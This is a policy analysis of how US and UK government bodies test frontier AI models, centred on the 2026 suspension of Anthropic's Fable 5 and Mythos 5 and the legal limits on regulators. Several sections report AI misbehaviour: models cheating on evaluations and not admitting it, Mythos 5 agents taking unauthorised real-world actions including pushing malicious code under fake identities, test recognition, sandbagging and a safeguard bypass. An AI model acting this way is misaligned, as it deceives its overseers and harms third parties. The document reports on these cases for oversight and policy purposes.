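Testing before release lets the developer fix weaknesses that testers find in the safeguards before any customer uses the product. Testers can also report a dangerous capability while the company is still deciding who should get the model. But the results can become outdated quickly. Mythos Preview improved within a month while keeping the same name.

Testers who wait until release can examine the product people use, including its interface and connections to other software. They can also repeat the test after an update. But if the model is open-weight, copies are already in circulation before testing starts.

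UK AISI has recently lost some of its early access to models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Neither side had said whether the institute would receive the model later. Two weeks afterwards, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

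Mythos 5.1 also shows why a test result for a model may not apply to a product that uses it. Mythos and Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, use the same underlying model, but Ticong explains that Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. Testers could learn something about both by measuring the shared model's maximum capability, but they would learn little about Mythos by testing Fable's safeguards. Neither test would show how a company's own application behaves after its engineers have added private data and tools.

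### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A high score can also come from cheating. CAISI searched its old test records for cases where a model solved a task by exploiting a loophole in the test. NIST reports that such cases made up at least 0.3% of the records on one cyber benchmark and 4.8% on another. In the second, models crashed the target server without using the weakness they were supposed to exploit. Some models looked up answers on the internet. CAISI recommends that testers review the records, close loopholes and state the rules clearly in the task.

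UK AISI counted attempts instead of successes, so its figures are higher. It ran 475 tests on each of five models, and all five tried to cheat, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

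The institute therefore reviews test records by hand before publishing capability results. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but acknowledges that its methods may work less well on more capable models. The checks also take time, and UK AISI warns that faster releases could leave too little time to get reliable results.

In July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI test took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full capabilities. The unauthorised actions occurred in 10 runs. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent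 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

The behaviour began on July 25, but the institute noticed it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour. Errors in some of the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. UK AISI has since promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each run, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. Restricting internet access makes a test safer but less like a real attack, and the institute says it wants to keep as much realism as it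 can.

It is hard to know how the agent would have behaved if it had been certain the targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulations for UK AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

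Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Ticong reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, though the company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. If recognition explains much of the drop, the newer model is less of an improvement than it appears.

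Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. The institute has also compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

### Subjects outside the tests

Both bodies concentrate on security, so their tests leave out much of what an ordinary buyer needs to know. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models cover hacking, programming, science, mathematics and resistance to misuse. They don't measure how often a model gives wrong medical advice, treats job applicants unfairly or misleads a customer about a loan.

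There are partial exceptions. CAISI tests whether models repeat the Chinese government's positions, which is a kind of political bias, and the results vary with the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, repeated about 26% of these positions when CAISI asked in Chinese but 7% in English. CAISI's hijacking tests touch on privacy, since some agents sent users' login details to an attacker. UK AISI has studied flattery by chatbots, political persuasion and the information chatbots give voters, and in 2025 it took part in an international exercise on testing agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It published this work as research, not as required checks on particular products.

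When the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to see bias and discrimination as a priority. He said it was unclear who would deal with those harms if the British institute did not.

Another part of NIST may fill some of the gap. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 NIST unveiled an AI Technology Evaluation, which will use unpublished data to grade models in selected areas. What appears to be NIST's own description of the programme places it in the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI. The evaluation's value to a hospital or a bank will depend on which areas NIST selects.

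## What happens when a test finds a problem?

Under the agreements, testers report a problem privately to the developer, and the developer decides what to do. It can fix the problem, postpone the release, describe the result in the model's system card (the report on testing that developers usually publish with a new model), or do nothing. No published term requires it to fix, delay or disclose anything. The unpublished texts may contain such a duty, but customers and investors can't rely on it because they can't read those texts.

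The government can still act outside the agreements. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market within hours. The warning that prompted this came from a private company, not a government tester.

### A finding that led to a repair

The agreements worked well in July 2025, when OpenAI quickly repaired the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI's reports led to similar repairs. OpenAI said that September that the institute had found ways to get malicious content in or out of the product without triggering moderation, and that the company had changed the product's configuration to stop this.

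These were easy cases for a voluntary system. The flaws in OpenAI's product were clear, and the company could fix them quickly and had good reason to do so before criminals found them. OpenAI itself told its users of the ChatGPT Agent flaws about two months later. A voluntary system is harder to rely on when the repair makes the product worse or the developer doesn't accept that the problem is serious, and both happened with Claude Fable 5.

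### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Like their 5.1 successors, they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with safeguards that redirect risky requests, mainly about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards and was released only to members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so they can find and fix weaknesses in important software.

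Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of testing. UK AISI, however, had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, so the aim is to make them slow and costly enough for the company to catch them in time. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the US government several times about the planned release and that the government did not object.

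Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading developers' models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

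The two sides describe June 12 differently. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate and that officials imposed the controls reluctantly.

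At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company that certain exports need a licence. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics.

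Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. The export control therefore cut off American customers from a product released three days earlier. One American customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

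Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick granted a partial exemption that let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and let its own foreign employees use the model. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed off the market.

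Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report. The company said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

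Anthropic published four commitments to the government at the same time:

- to give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
- to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and share new safeguards so that the government can test them
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
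- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation

Lutnick's conditions for lifting the controls also included reporting malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic agreed to all this while its best public product was offline, so the promises were hardly voluntary in the ordinary sense. But none of the four published commitments sets a deadline, gives the government a veto, or requires Anthropic to delay a release after a bad result.

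### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic bases its case on a comparison with weaker models. Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If those results are correct, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get easily. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research.

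Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and they also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. This complaint has some merit. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and Fable 5's safeguards kept those capabilities from the public. An official who learned of one way around the safeguards could reasonably want time to look for others.

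The government also had older reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe a dispute over the earlier Mythos model. Officials had approved access for 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report may have triggered the ban without being its main cause.

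On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument. It named other models that could do the same things, while officials have not publicly identified anything in Amazon's report that only Fable 5 could do. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and its first account was incomplete. On June 12 it described a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code until June 30.

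Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer could have provided. The UK government, summarising two years of testing by UK AISI, reported that the safeguards on every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. A rule requiring bypass-proof safeguards would have kept all of those systems off the market.

The argument was hard to settle because the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on added capability if Anthropic's comparison is right. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but someone would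 still have to decide what score should stop a release and who has the authority to stop it.

### What the testing agreements contributed

The agreements had little to do with the ban. A private company's researchers found the bypass, their chief executive reported it to the Treasury, and the Commerce Department acted under export control law. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

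CAISI is part of the same department, but it is unclear whether its staff assessed Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter. On June 18, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him which technical evaluations the decision was based on and who had taken part in them. They also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard.

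Testing played a larger part in ending the ban. CAISI could compare the old safeguards with the new ones, which gave officials a technical basis for letting Fable 5 return. But by Anthropic's account, CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too. If so, its findings offered little support for shutting the model down.

UK AISI's work before the release had much less effect. The institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, the most serious kind in Anthropic's own classification, and the visible result was a sentence in the launch announcement. Amazon's finding, which Anthropic put in the mildest category, led to a worldwide shutdown. The comparison is imperfect because UK AISI had not completed its jailbreak, but the consequences seem to have depended more on who heard about each finding, and what powers they had, than on how severe it was.

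### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the ban, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The reason was the model's general level of ability, which a source called "Mythos-like", and the article mentions no particular flaw.

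OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) a limited preview for partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead, and the company set the general release for July 9.

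A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This matches Executive Order 14409, which does not authorise a licensing requirement. But in June an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but refusing would have been a considerable risk because the government was keeping its main rival's models offline at the time.

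The delay gave CAISI time to test the model while most customers waited, which is more influence than its agreements formally provide. But OpenAI's customers could not know what test result would end the wait, or what would happen if CAISI found a serious problem.

### Who else learns of a finding

Customers often learn of a problem late, if at all. OpenAI's users read about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after they were fixed, and Fable 5's users learned something was wrong when the service stopped. In its June commitments, Anthropic promised to notify government officials of significant jailbreaks and to send them its threat reports before publication. The commitments include no similar promise to the businesses that build products on its models. No published term of the agreements requires CAISI to warn those businesses, or the regulators that oversee banks and hospitals using the same model.

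There are good reasons to keep some findings private for a while. For example, a detailed report on an unrepaired jailbreak would help attackers. This justifies delaying the technical details until the developer has fixed the problem, but not permanently withholding the fact that testers found a problem, how serious it was, or whether the repair worked.

UK AISI is more open. It has published results for named models and a report on industry trends. It also disclosed the unauthorised actions that AI agents took during its own tests in July. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) covered the disclosure on August 6, nine days after the institute noticed the behaviour. The incident was embarrassing for the institute as well as the developers, so publishing it counts in the institute's favour.

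### The halt to CAISI's publications

By contrast, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. The Journal reported on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, that the White House was reining in the centre, according to the letter by Budd (2026). CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards therefore reached the public through Anthropic, the company it had tested. In its summary, Anthropic does not explain how CAISI attacked the safeguards, how often it succeeded, or whether it had reservations.

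The halt was not immediate or complete. The assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, and UK AISI and CAISI updated the Kimi K3 assessment on August 12. Readers could learn that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in tests, but had no comparable CAISI report on the safeguards of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

Members of both parties have objected. Budd, a Republican, had already asked the White House to let publication resume. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study them in the AI Action Plan. He also asked why CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements and why officials had blocked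 its reports.

In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of August 3, five Democratic senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable weakness or an unacceptable capability, and whether a company could present technical evidence or appeal. They supported action against real threats, but warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. Anthropic took a similar position in its statement on the ban, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

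In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, ABC News reported.

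## Where do the government's legal powers over an AI model end?

No federal law lets CAISI demand a model, order a repair or stop a release, and UK AISI appears to lack these powers too. Other American officials can act on a finding, but Congress gave them their powers for other purposes, such as controlling exports or choosing government suppliers. The Commerce Department used the most forceful of these powers against Anthropic in June 2026, on a legal theory that no court has tested.

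### The limits on the testers

NIST cannot punish a company that ignores its advice, and Executive Order 14409 did not change that. Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

This limit applies only to what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Under section 5 of the White House text, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials kept its model for longer than 30 days.

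UK AISI is not a regulator either, and its access to models still seems to depend on developers' consent. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the model's release. An agency with a statutory right of access would probably have used that right to get the model.

That leaves powers that belong to other American authorities, and lawsuits that states or private parties can bring:

| Power | What it can achieve | What its user must show | How a company can fight it |
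|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | A licence requirement before foreigners get the model | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, or a technology essential to national security | Argue in federal court that the department exceeded its powers |
| Government purchasing | Exclusion from an agency's purchases and its contractors' work | A security risk in the agency's supply chain | Challenge the exclusion in federal court |
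| Consumer protection | An order to stop a practice | Deception, or substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Contest the case before the agency or in court |
| Liability suit | Damages, and sometimes a court order | Usually a breach of a legal duty, and harm that the breach caused | Defend the case at trial, then appeal |

### The legal grounds for the Commerce letter

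In his letter of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown examined:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- **15 CFR 744.22(b)**, part of the department's export regulations, lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for specific exports. BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

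The Commerce Department had never used the first power before, an export control expert told Reuters in a report carried by Dawn. But BIS has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign person in every country, as defined to exclude permanent US residents.

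The restriction was therefore much broader than the stated danger. A risk from Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Norway. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern.

The department may also have skipped the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology. In their June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress asked whether it had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the department's letter needed no interagency review. That may answer the objection for the military intelligence rule, but it does not explain how the department met the separate requirements for emerging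 technologies.

### Is a model "technology"?

Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Blueprints for a controlled jet engine are one example. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that people needed Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

The department's legal powers depend on which part of the model it wants to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights, or trained parameters, fit the definition best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect the company's own foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

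Some outputs could also qualify, such as working attack code, which might count as information needed to use controlled hacking software. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models themselves, and most of what they write has nothing to do with controlled items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the further problem that a future output does not exist yet, and BIS has previously said that merely potential access to technology is not a "release" of it.

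### Is remote access an export?

The department's case is weakest on whether giving a foreigner access to the model counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

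BIS's own advice points the same way. Companies had asked it how the rules applied to cloud computing, and it answered in three advisory opinions:

- **2009:** The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computing capacity. It concluded that the provider is not the exporter when a customer uses that capacity to produce data and sends the data abroad.
- **2011:** BIS applied the same reasoning to the provider's foreign IT staff. The provider does not need deemed export licences for them, even if they can see customers' controlled data.
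- **2014:** The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) considered an online store whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. It concluded that no export of the software takes place.

The 2014 opinion is the closest match, because Anthropic's customers also use a program that stays on someone else's servers. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), that opinion allowed online software companies to grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export. But the firm cautions that BIS was answering questions about particular facts, not writing rules for every cloud service.

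The department could argue that a model differs from an accounting program, which processes the figures a customer enters, because a model can give the customer technical knowledge they did not have. Users can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version. The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories use distillation to extract its models' capabilities.

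*Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (Freshfields, 2026) notes that remote access to controlled technology can also count as an export. For example, letting a foreign engineer read a controlled blueprint on an American server can be an export even if the file stays there. The dispute is therefore about whether using a model reveals the technology inside it, which it mostly doesn't for ordinary customers.

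### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to give BIS clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under US jurisdiction when the commerce secretary determines that their use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The senators behind a companion bill said the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). One of them, Dave McCormick, said BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone uses such chips remotely to train a model. If he is right about chips, BIS presumably also lacks the authority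 to require a license for remote use of a model.

Mayer Brown draws a similar conclusion from the bill's existence. The bill is useful evidence, but not proof, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Freshfields reported that the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. If the bill becomes law, BIS will still have to write rules on which items and uses it covers, and someone could dispute whether a model is one of those items.

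### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5, challenged the letter in a federal court in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

Legion argued that the department had exceeded every law it could have relied on. These included the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is the basis for many sanctions but protects the flow of "informational materials". Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision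 against the administration's emergency tariffs.

The 2018 act left challengers little choice but to argue this way. It exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency's reasoning. A challenger can still argue that the department lacked this power or violated the Constitution, but will find it harder to win by showing that the evidence was weak. Anthropic's tests of rival models, which suggested that Amazon's finding was minor, might therefore not have helped Legion much.

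Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A ban that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a court rules, and no judge answered that question here, so the department remains free to try the same theory again.

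### Test results as evidence for export control

Test results could support an export restriction. Kessler told a House committee that the June decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessing models, S&P Global reported. He did not describe any particular CAISI test as the basis for the letter.

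No published rule requires BIS to obtain a CAISI finding before it restricts a model, or to lift a restriction when CAISI is satisfied. When Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on June 26, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios. He did not explain how much risk would have been acceptable.

Another gap in export control is that it does not cover Americans, and testing cannot fill that gap. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, but a developer that could might have kept serving American customers, including any criminals among them.

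### Government purchasing

The government can also refuse to buy a model. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*, the company complained in its lawsuit that Hegseth did not explain how Claude posed a risk, and he had called the technology "exquisite" a week before the designation. Hegseth also announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department, Rasser writes.

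Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge concluded the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the administration's position in contract negotiations.

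In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the two courts considered parallel designations under different laws. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, the company asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

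The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer that hosts and updates its own model, regardless of test results. But in the California case, Anthropic won partly because there was no credible threat. A sound government test showing a real danger would have made the Pentagon's decision easier to defend there.

Ordinary purchasing is a simpler way for the government to act on test results. An agency can write a required level of performance into a contract and reject a product that falls short, without having to prove that the product threatens the nation. CAISI's existing work with the General Services Administration could support such decisions. But other customers could still buy a product that an agency rejected.

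### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices by demanding documents, bringing cases and negotiating binding settlements. It can use these powers to take an AI system out of use, at least at one company. In 2023, it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had failed to prevent harm from false facial recognition matches, and reached a settlement that banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

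A government test would be most useful to the FTC if it contradicted a developer's advertising. Suppose CAISI had shown a company that its chatbot could leak customers' passwords, and the company then promised customers that it could not. The FTC could use the test result as evidence that the promise was false and that the company knew it.

A dangerous capability is a harder case, because a developer that describes the capability honestly has not deceived anyone. The commission would then have to show unfairness, which could be difficult because the likely victims of a cyberattack may never have used the product. The commission also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the basic ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission's main power to seek injunctions does not let it recover consumers'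 money. The current administration may not want an aggressive FTC. Its AI Action Plan called for a review of the commission's past investigations and orders to find any that unduly burden AI innovation.

### Liability suits

States and private parties can sue, usually after something has gone wrong. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI because AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

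In such a case, a government test could matter most to the question of whether the harm was foreseeable. If testers had warned a developer that its agents tended to escape their restrictions, a plaintiff could argue that the company knew of the danger and failed to act. In civil cases, federal courts can generally admit findings from an authorised government investigation unless there is reason to distrust them. Congress has made an exception that bars the use of NIST's reports on building failures as evidence in suits for damages over those failures, but the exception does not mention AI.

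Plaintiffs would first have to obtain the findings, which CAISI no longer publishes. The prospect of lawsuits gives developers more reason to repair flaws that testers have documented, but it could also discourage them from agreeing to tests, which is a serious drawback while testing remains voluntary.

Another suit asks a court to act before any specific disaster. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the nonprofits won, a judge would impose a restriction that no American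 regulator has clear authority to impose.

### Are case-by-case powers enough?

Kessler defended the current approach before the House committee. He expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

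His position lets officials respond within hours to a threat that nobody foresaw, and it spares developers of ordinary models from applying for permission. But it also makes a supposedly voluntary testing process closer to an implied threat. A company that stays out may get a letter like the one Anthropic received, and it has no published standard for judging that risk.

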